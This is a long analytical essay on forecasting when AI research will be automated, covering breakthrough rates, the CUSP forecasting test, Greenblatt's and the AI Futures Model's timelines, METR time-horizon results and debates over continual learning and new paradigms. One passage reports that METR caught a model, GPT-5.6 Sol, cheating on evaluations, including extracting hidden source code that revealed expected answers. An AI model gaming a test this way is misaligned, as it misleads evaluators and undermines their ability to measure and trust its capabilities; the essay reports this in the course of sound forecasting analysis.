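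One study in the catalogue suggests that new papers in large fields are unlikely to displace established work. Across 90 million papers, the disruptive share fell from about 49% to 13% as fields grew. But a field that grew more than fourfold while its disruptive share fell this much would still produce more disruptive papers than before.

Studies of AI itself conflict. A study of 646,100 AI papers found that average disruptiveness fell from 1950 to 2014, then rose until the data ended in 2019, as deep learning spread. A study of AI patents from 1976 to 2020 found that disruptiveness declined in nearly every branch over the last two decades. The rise in papers' disruptiveness fits the idea that a new paradigm temporarily makes breakthroughs easier to find. But both datasets end before reasoning models appeared, so we cannot tell whether the rise lasted.

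Another study, of 143,000 AI researchers, is relevant to the commenter's discount for newcomers. It found that researchers' papers became less novel and less disruptive after they moved from universities to companies. This might mean that a larger industrial workforce adds fewer breakthroughs than its size suggests, or that companies keep their best discoveries secret.

None of these studies directly measures trend-breaking breakthroughs. A Nobel-winning 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which introduced a way of calculating the structure of electrons, scores −0.22 because it made earlier theorems more useful instead of replacing them. Reasoning models build on existing language models and might score low for the same reason. Still, the studies give little support to the idea that the breakthrough rate rises in proportion to research effort. Estimates of the yearly number of highly disruptive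 works range from no growth to a doubling over several decades, so the field's larger size probably justifies raising Greenblatt's rate only slightly.

### Can AI foresee breakthroughs?

AI could raise the breakthrough rate by running more experiments or by choosing better ones. To choose better, it would need some ability to predict which ideas will work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a test of this ability called CUSP. The test covers 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines from January 2024 to March 2026. Most are notable results rather than paradigm shifts. The natural science advances came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances came from benchmark records and lists of leading papers.

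The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, on advances that became public after the models' training data ended. They wrote up to four kinds of question about each advance. The models had to predict whether a specific claim would come true, pick the method that led to the result from several options, propose a method of their own, or predict the date. Some of the claims were altered versions that did not come true.

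On the yes-or-no questions, the models did no better than chance, with average accuracy ranging from 46.4% in materials science to 51.6% in medicine. Some models tended to answer yes to every question and others no, and all were overconfident. They were better at recognising the right method, averaging from 48.1% in chemistry to 65.4% in environmental science, with 53.4% in AI. The methods they proposed earned less than half the available marks even in biology, their best field. These marks may understate the models' ability, since a proposal can differ from the published method and still work.

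The models' predicted dates were also too late. The median error ranged from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. Assigning every advance the average date of the whole set would have been more accurate than all six models, though nobody could have known that average beforehand. The researchers separately asked when an AI would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, given a record of 79.6% in April 2026. Every model's predicted date was later than May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded that score.

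Missing knowledge explains only part of this. Giving the models more information from before the cutoff improved their forecasts, but the forecasts remained poor. People did better with the same information. On 100 advances in AI, they answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67% of the time, compared with 40%. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and many of the advances had already happened when the participants answered. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

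Scale AI's *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments, and likewise finds that they often struggle. Predicting outcomes is closer to the daily work of research, because somebody who can predict an outcome can skip the experiment. Neither test shows that AI cannot produce breakthroughs. CUSP leaves open whether models would do better or worse at forecasting whole paradigms, and a model can help find an advance that it would not have predicted.

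An AI that can't predict well which ideas will work could still contribute by trying many of them, as Edison did with light bulb filaments. But testing a bad idea can take as much computing power as testing a good one. If AI mainly adds more ideas, the computing power available to test them will limit how much the breakthrough rate rises.

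## How do forecasts of automated AI research use the breakthrough rate, and how have they fared?

Forecasters can use a breakthrough rate as a number in a model or treat it as a reason to doubt an early date. Greenblatt did the latter with his estimate of about one trend-breaking breakthrough every ten years. The AI Futures Model, which came out a month after his essay, has no breakthrough rate. Results from 2026 allow a partial test of both forecasts.

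### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic published recommendations for the US government's AI action plan. It said it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In its formal submission, the company said only that such systems could arrive that soon. In September 2025 co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company still held roughly this view.

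In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt made Anthropic's prediction testable by taking it to mean that AI could automate AI research fully or almost fully, do the remote part of research in most other scientific fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI is obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%.

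He also wanted earlier signs of whether the prediction was on course. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and compressed its remaining events into 60% of the time.

| Date | What Anthropic's prediction seemed to require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day, and engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes two-week tasks, and engineers work almost three times as fast |
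| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks of many months, and engineers work five times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI fully or almost fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully or almost fully automates AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like the first row.

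### Why Greenblatt thought it would take a breakthrough

Greenblatt's 6% was based mainly on METR's time horizon trend, which projected horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. With horizons about half as long on real company tasks, AI would usually manage a day's work by then, which is far less than automating all research engineering. He concluded that powerful AI by early 2027 would probably need an algorithmic breakthrough.

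AI could also beat the trend by speeding up its own development, but Greenblatt expected a large effect only from much more capable systems. Companies might also find a better way to scale up reinforcement learning, though he argued against this in a separate essay. He later explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that he had thought progress in 2025 was unusually fast because reinforcement learning still offered some easy gains.

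The time horizon might also grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. For engineering to be automated by the end of 2026, nearly all of this effect would have had to occur within two doublings, as the horizon rose from about two hours to eight. Greenblatt thought that a faster-than-exponential curve could fit the past data with the right choice of parameters, but that a plain exponential was simpler and fit better.

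He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself. In about 18 months, AI had gone from barely able to do software engineering on its own to fairly good at it, and the benchmarks that measured this would soon be too easy. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make a company's engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. But he thought that even if engineering were fully automated by then, powerful AI probably wouldn't arrive by early 2027.

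Greenblatt did not calculate the 6% from a breakthrough rate, but we can check whether it is consistent with one. At one breakthrough every ten years, the constant-rate model gives a 14% chance of at least one in the 18 months from November 2025 to the end of April 2027. Some of those breakthroughs would come too late or be too small. If half were early and large enough, the relevant rate would be one every 20 years and the chance would be 7%, close to his estimate. At one breakthrough every two years, again counting only half, the chance would be 31%.

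### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, the second ends with an AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's, and the third covers self-improvement after that.

In the first stage, the model extends METR's time horizon trend until it reaches the horizon that an automated coder would need. The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The forecasters can therefore account for slower growth in chips and staff, or for faster research with AI's help.

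They also allow each doubling of the horizon to need less progress than the one before. For example, suppose effective compute grows by a steady percentage, the next doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 90% as long as the last. All the remaining doublings together then take

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

after which the horizon is infinite. If each doubling takes 99% as long as the last, the total is 400 months, or about 33 years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, explains that he set this ratio partly by intuition and partly by how well it fitted past data. He gives about a 90% chance that growth is faster than exponential, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

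The second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, better taste makes research more productive, but ideas get harder to find. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies useful research effort by 10^m, while the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. If m is greater than β, better taste alone makes progress faster and faster. This happens in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings.

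### Does the model include breakthroughs?

The model has no explicit term for breakthroughs. Its documentation lists three things that could change the time horizon trend: slower growth in inputs, faster research with AI's help, and doublings that get easier. Kokotajlo's list of doubts about the trend includes a question about modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope.

Past breakthroughs still affect the results. The forecasters estimate β from the history of AI progress, using a simulation that Lifland recalls starting in 2012 or 2015. Both dates precede the transformer, so the estimate reflects whatever the transformer contributed to the average pace of progress.

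Kokotajlo comes close to using a breakthrough rate in a footnote. He prefers a smooth curve that rises to an infinite horizon, but says that someone could instead assume a sudden shift at an unknown time. The chance that the shift had already happened should then rise fairly smoothly over time, as it would with a constant breakthrough rate.

Both forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range in both directions, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Neither cited the frequency of past breakthroughs.

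Kokotajlo also doubts that automating AI research requires a paradigm shift. He thinks AI may still lack the ability to keep learning after training, or to learn from as little data as people do, but he considers it plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate research anyway. He expects the paradigm shifts that provide these abilities to come soon after automation has greatly sped up research.

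### How much difference would a breakthrough term make?

Kokotajlo reported two results that allow a rough estimate. With a plain exponential trend and his other settings unchanged, the model predicts an automated coder in 2034. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it seemed to after 2024, the date becomes 2030.

Suppose, then, that the trend would produce an automated coder at the start of 2034, eight years after the start of 2026. A breakthrough after t years makes progress 1.75 times as fast from then on, which is the difference between doubling every seven months and every four. The automated coder then arrives after

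t + (8 − t)/1.75 years

We can combine this with the constant-rate model, counting only the first breakthrough.

| Breakthrough rate | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2032 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | Start of 2034 |
| One every ten years | 10% | 28% | 43% | Mid-2033 |
| One every two years | 39% | 81% | 94% | Early 2031 |

At Greenblatt's rate, the possibility of a breakthrough brings the median forward by only about six months, but it creates a 28% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2031, which would be impossible on the trend alone. The real model's forecast already spans many years because its creators are unsure of the settings, so adding the possibility of a breakthrough would change that forecast less than this example suggests.

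### Counting breakthroughs twice, or not at all

Whether a forecaster should add such a term depends on how they measured the trend. Suppose a measure doubles once a year, and a breakthrough about every ten years adds three more doublings at once. A ten-year record with one breakthrough then contains 13 doublings, or 1.3 a year. Extending this average gives 3.9 doublings over the next three years. That total already includes 0.9 from breakthroughs (0.1 breakthroughs a year, times three doublings each, times three years), so a forecaster who adds another 0.9 counts them twice.

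However, progress would be less even than the average suggests. There is a 74% chance of no breakthrough in those three years, which would leave three doublings, and a 26% chance of at least one, which would bring the total to six or more. If automated research is five doublings away, a forecaster who extends the average will rule it out within three years, although the true chance is 26%. There is also a 37% chance that a ten-year record contains no breakthroughs, in which case the trend leaves them out.

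Forecasters can avoid counting breakthroughs twice by measuring the slope between them and modeling the breakthroughs separately. For AI, they could extend only the faster growth since 2024 and add a term for future breakthroughs. This assumes that the most recent breakthrough will keep growth faster. Kokotajlo doubted this in December 2025 because he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of companies' training compute.

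Forecasters can also count AI assistance twice. Greenblatt notes that his dates already assume that progress speeds up as full automation gets closer. If AI assistance makes progress faster for a year, he partly expected that, so he should not shorten his timelines again by the full amount.

Scenario writers are more likely to leave out rare events. Lifland points out that if an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next month will never include it. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few of them.

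### How did the time horizon forecasts do?

The trend that Greenblatt cited proved too slow. In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. AI had therefore reached both December figures more than seven months early. A doubling every seven months would have put the 50% horizon at only about 7 or 8 hours in May. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 50% figure does not show how far ahead of the trend the model was.

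Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a similar forecast in January 2026. Her median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, a little above the trend. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

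Later models were even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. They caught the model cheating more often than any public model they had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Greenblatt had warned that METR's tasks might no longer be useful by the end of 2026.

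The readings do not show that AI was keeping up with Anthropic's prediction. Halving Mythos Preview's 16 hours, as Greenblatt suggested for company tasks, gives 8 hours, the working day that his reconstruction of the prediction required in March. But by June, the reconstruction required AI to succeed the vast majority of the time on tasks that take a day or two, which would correspond to 16 to 32 hours on METR's tasks. At 80% success, Mythos Preview reached only about 3 hours.

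### Results on real company work

OpenAI has since published results on real tasks. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%) but poorly at building environments for training and testing models (29%).

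These figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. If OpenAI's best models do at least as well on METR's tasks as Mythos Preview did, their horizon on real work is less than a fifth of their horizon on METR's tasks, rather than half. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If staff now delegate harder tasks, the figures understate the progress.

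In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters should rely on such data instead of METR's trend. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers. The comparison covers only five months, and OpenAI's changing mix of tasks affects it too. But the AI Futures Model and Greenblatt's forecast both rely on converting benchmark horizons into real work, and the OpenAI data suggest that this conversion is a large source of error.

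| Kind of task | What Greenblatt expected in November 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours and about 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Work inside AI companies | More than 50% success on day-long engineering tasks by early 2027 | 35% success at OpenAI on research tasks of four to eight hours, reported in November 2026 |
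| Large software tasks that are cheap and easy to check | A 50% horizon about four times as long as on METR's tasks | About 20 times as long, by his estimate in early 2026 |

Greenblatt was therefore too cautious about benchmarks and far too cautious about easily checked software, but may have been slightly too optimistic about ordinary work inside companies. The second row compares different kinds of work, though, and OpenAI's agents could still catch up with his forecast, which was for early 2027.

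### How the forecasters changed their dates

In early 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 had all exceeded his expectations. Time horizons had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. He also expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026.

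Demonstrations of AI working on very large software projects also impressed Greenblatt. Claude had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, almost entirely on its own. In Greenblatt's own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two projects, though the code quality was low. He explains that AI can write tests for such a project and then keep improving the program until it passes them, so an occasional bad decision does little harm.

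This changed his mind about faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that can always notice and fix its mistakes could in principle complete a task of any length. He thinks progress on easily checked software has already reached the point where each doubling is easier than the last, somewhat earlier than he had expected.

Most AI research is different, because checking a result often takes an expensive experiment or good judgement. When Greenblatt gave AI a difficult research task, it made as much progress as a strong professional would make in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week. It was weakest at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He expects that, at the current pace, AI will need at least several years to match top experts' research taste. This is one reason his estimate is still below 30%.

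He changed his forecast because existing methods improved faster than he expected. His main reasons did not include a new breakthrough or a different breakthrough rate, even though that rate had been part of his case against above-trend progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their forecasts earlier. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By April he had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. In August AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and said it was somewhat more confident in them.

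These changes are smaller than the effect of correcting the model itself. The December 2025 version predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the version published with *AI 2027*. The biggest reason was that the old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before full coding automation. It had assumed, for example, that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast, even as ideas became harder to find.

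### Was it a breakthrough, scaling or AI assistance?

The best evidence about the cause is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is sure faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance would have raised it by about 80% and other factors by about 20%.

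According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. His rule that engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress about 70% faster may still have been about right, since Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. If the polls are accurate, he was mainly wrong about how soon such speed-ups would come. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

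METR's estimate also depends on the method and data used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also warns that the tasks in the index are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

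If AI assistance was the main cause, other companies with similar AI should have sped up too. OpenAI's data are only weak evidence of this. On OpenAI's own version of the Capabilities Index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. The two versions may not be fully comparable, but OpenAI's small speedup means the cause could be specific to Anthropic, such as a better training method.

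Outsiders cannot rule out such a breakthrough. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says that revealing exactly what is driving the speed-up might show other companies how to go faster. The driver could be an algorithmic discovery or better ways of using AI in research. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

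If AI did cause most of the speed-up, it seems to have done so mainly by helping people carry out their own ideas. OpenAI's specialists said the key ideas behind its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining specialists had developed solutions with AI, and one said AI had suggested important ideas.

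The evidence therefore favors AI assistance over a breakthrough, but only moderately. Greenblatt's estimate of the breakthrough rate could be correct even though his forecast was too cautious, because the forecast also depended on how soon he expected AI to speed up its own development.

### Is the early-2027 prediction still open?

Anthropic's prediction has not yet come true, but Greenblatt's deadline for it is not until July 2027. In his reconstruction, AI would be automating research engineering by December 2026. In November, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

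Other findings make a late surprise harder to dismiss. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

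In November 2025 Greenblatt said he would raise his forecasts if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually completing multi-week tasks inside AI companies. He would then put the chance of full research automation before May 2027 at perhaps 20%, and of powerful AI by early 2027 at perhaps 15%. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about six times with Claude Mythos 5, which would meet the first condition if we took such polls at face value. OpenAI's results suggest that AI was nowhere near meeting the second.

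Even after the deadline passes, the outcome may be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Greenblatt gave the prediction a 94% chance of failing, so a failure would favour his forecast over a 50% forecast by a factor of less than two. If powerful AI arrives on time, the result would favour the 50% forecast by a factor of about eight.

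## Does automating AI research need a breakthrough at all?

The breakthrough rate matters most to people who think AI research cannot be automated without a breakthrough. Some researchers expect existing methods to be enough with more computing power and engineering. Others think these methods lack one or two components, and a few expect a new paradigm to replace them.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to remove. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased models, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. The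 sample is small and not random, and the academics did not all agree. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas.

### The case that existing methods are enough

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will exist that can build its own successor without human involvement. That is at least twice Greenblatt's estimate for full automation by the same date. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Clark does not require the AI to work as fast as human researchers.

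Clark bases his forecast on public evidence, mainly rapid gains on benchmarks that resemble parts of AI research.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported problems in real software (SWE-Bench) | About 2% in late 2023 | 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5% in September 2024 | 95.5% in December 2025 |
| Competing in machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% in October 2024 | 64.4% in February 2026 |
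| Making the training of a small language model faster | 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 | 52 times as fast in April 2026 |

On the last task, a person would need four to eight hours to make training four times as fast. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where it has to improve small language models by training them further. The best systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the developers' own versions of those models.

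Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall trend. But these benchmarks are all limited to tasks with answers a computer can mark. OpenAI also argued in February 2026 that a widely used version of SWE-Bench no longer measured coding ability well, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Success rates on real research tasks are much lower, as OpenAI's results showed. Clark concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it is not yet clear how much of the research it can do.

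Clark argues that AI research needs few radical ideas. Researchers mostly take a system that works, make it larger or give it more data, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. They also run many variations of existing experiments, and AI could choose the variations. An idea like the transformer occasionally comes along, but Clark thinks most progress comes from the routine work. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but could still improve itself more slowly without them.

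The history of AI algorithms gives this argument mixed support. GPT-3 improved on earlier models mainly through scale, but the transformer may account for much of the algorithmic progress in pretraining. If rare ideas matter that much, an AI that does only routine work might build its own successor and still fall short of full automation, because human researchers would make faster progress than it would.

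Kokotajlo also argues from deep learning's track record, writing in AI Futures Project's December 2025 update that the last ten years have been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". That record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what deep learning can never do. But it is weaker evidence that no breakthrough is needed, because researchers overcame some of those limits with new methods, including the transformer and reasoning models.

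If budgets kept growing but AI stopped improving at research that a computer cannot grade, that would be strong evidence against this view. One participant in a forum discussion proposed a deadline of 2030 to 2032, by which time they expect growth in computing power to slow and easily available training data to run out. If scaled-up language models have not fully automated AI research by then, they probably need something new.

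### What might be missing?

Around the start of 2025, Greenblatt took an intermediate position. He thought that scaling up existing approaches could make a company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster, but that full automation would probably need "additional qualitatively different components". He added that these might come quickly once AI had sped up research, and might look no more like breakthroughs than letting a language model act repeatedly on its own results. On this view, how long they take depends on how much AI helps researchers, so a rate based on past human research could be too low.

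Kokotajlo gives two plausible limits. The first is a lack of continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills without losing old ones. The second is poor data efficiency, meaning that AI learns too little from a given amount of experience.

Continual learning could matter because human researchers spend years learning which ideas work and why others failed. A language model's parameters stay fixed after release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains, so it does not learn from its work in this way. Training it only on new material tends to erase much of what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

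Developers have partial solutions. They can mix old training material with the new, or train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest unchanged. They can also let the model retrieve stored notes, or give it more text at once. Some models can take in one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for several novels.

Two designs from Google go further. Titans, from December 2024, has a small memory module that changes its own parameters when it receives surprising information. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines layers that adapt quickly with layers that change slowly and preserve older knowledge. A model built this way beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but the largest version tested had 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not show whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual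 learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks such work often sets too modest a goal. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent 20 years learning new ways to think. He also does not believe that a language model with fixed parameters could criticise or build on a wholly new science after being given a textbook on it.

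A reader of Byrnes's post pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method from Sakana AI that uses a second network to turn new information into added parameters almost instantly. Byrnes replied that this still was not what he meant. The reader suspected that they really disagreed about whether current models understand anything deeply, before the question of further learning.

There is less direct evidence about data efficiency. People can learn to drive from a few hours of lessons, without a million examples. The difference could matter for AI research because companies can afford few of their largest experiments, so they have little experience of what works at full scale. Better training text has improved pretraining, but it does not solve this problem. Kokotajlo thought there had been some progress on both limits, but he would not have been very surprised if it had closed only a small fraction of the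 gap with humans. He also thought AI might reach human level on both within a few years.

Even if both limits remain, AI companies may be able to work around them. Kokotajlo suggests that a model could compensate for inefficient learning by learning from all its deployed copies at once. Developers could also update its parameters regularly, give it huge files of notes, and quickly build new training exercises for whatever it needs to learn.

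A reader of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) makes a similar suggestion. If a million copies of a model each worked for a week, together they would gain about 19,000 years of experience, which the company could use to train the next model. Byrnes thinks that training on their own mistakes would eventually make the models more confident in those mistakes and worse overall. Another reader replies that this need not happen if the models check their work against experiments. That seems right for research with cheap tests, but checking helps less when a test requires an expensive training run.

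The idea that a component is missing would lose support if a company fully automated its research using models with fixed parameters and good notes. If a company instead gave a leading model continual learning and humanlike data efficiency but still needed people to choose its research directions, that would show that these two components were not enough. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 15 of whom distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

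### The case for a new paradigm

Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that language models will never be enough. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he proposes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. Companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering, but he does not expect that to produce an AI that can carry out ambitious projects by itself, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue.

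Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks most of it runs a single learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain must be simple enough to fit in the human genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers without anyone more intelligent to assign the tasks or correct the mistakes. He concludes that a much better learning algorithm than today's is possible, and that researchers have not found it.

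The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but it does not show that AI research needs one. Byrnes believes that language models cannot get there, but says he will not argue for this in the essay. He believes it partly because they get most of their ability by imitating human text, which takes them quickly to existing human knowledge but not far beyond it. Training by trial and reward might take them further, though he doubts it will be enough.

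One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when people could have made them many years earlier and had a strong financial reason to look. But he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and notes that even a simple mathematical proof can take a long time to find.

Byrnes also believes that once the new paradigm starts producing impressive results, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years he attributes to the scenario in *AI 2027*. He compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more. He expects the progress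 from impressive results to superintelligence to take two years at most, even without AI speeding up the research. If he is right, the new paradigm would automate AI research at nearly the same time as most other intellectual work.

A critic of the essay thought that heavy investment in AI was evidence for gradual progress over Byrnes's view, by about two to one, because only the gradual view had predicted it. Evidence of that strength would lower a 50% belief in Byrnes's view to 33%, but a 90% belief only to 82%. The critic gave about a 65% chance that language models will basically have scaled to AGI or full research automation, assuming AGI arrives before 2035. They gave only about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress before full automation. The critic expects new technologies to work badly before they work well, so a new paradigm could arrive without a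 sudden advance.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn how the world works, largely by observing it, and use that knowledge to predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. But AI research takes place mostly in text and code, so language models could automate much of it even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence.

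Better benchmark scores alone will not refute Byrnes. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regrets using the word "plateau". He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming able to do everything else. In the interview, he admits that their recent abilities would probably have surprised him, but he still expects them to struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data. This makes his view harder to test. The clearest evidence against it would be language models that developed a new field of science over several years, or ran a full AI research programme, without people setting the direction.

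### How the disagreement affects the forecast

There are two routes to automated AI research in these arguments: existing methods may be enough, or a breakthrough may have to come first. Let w be the probability that existing methods are enough, and suppose that if they are, they have a 50% chance of automating research within five years. If they are not, the constant-rate model gives the chance of a breakthrough. For simplicity, suppose that any breakthrough then brings automation at once, and ignore the possibility that one might also speed up existing methods. The chance of automation within five years is then

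0.5w + (1 − w)(1 − e^(−5r))

where r is the number of breakthroughs per year.

| Probability that existing methods are enough | One breakthrough every ten years | One breakthrough every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 54% |
| 65% | 46% | 65% |
| 50% | 45% | 71% |
| 10% | 40% | 88% |

Going from one breakthrough every ten years to one every two raises the forecast by only about five percentage points for somebody who is 90% sure that existing methods are enough, but by nearly 50 points for somebody who is 90% sure that they are not. Changing the assumed 50% would move each person's forecasts at the two rates by the same amount, so these increases would stay the same.

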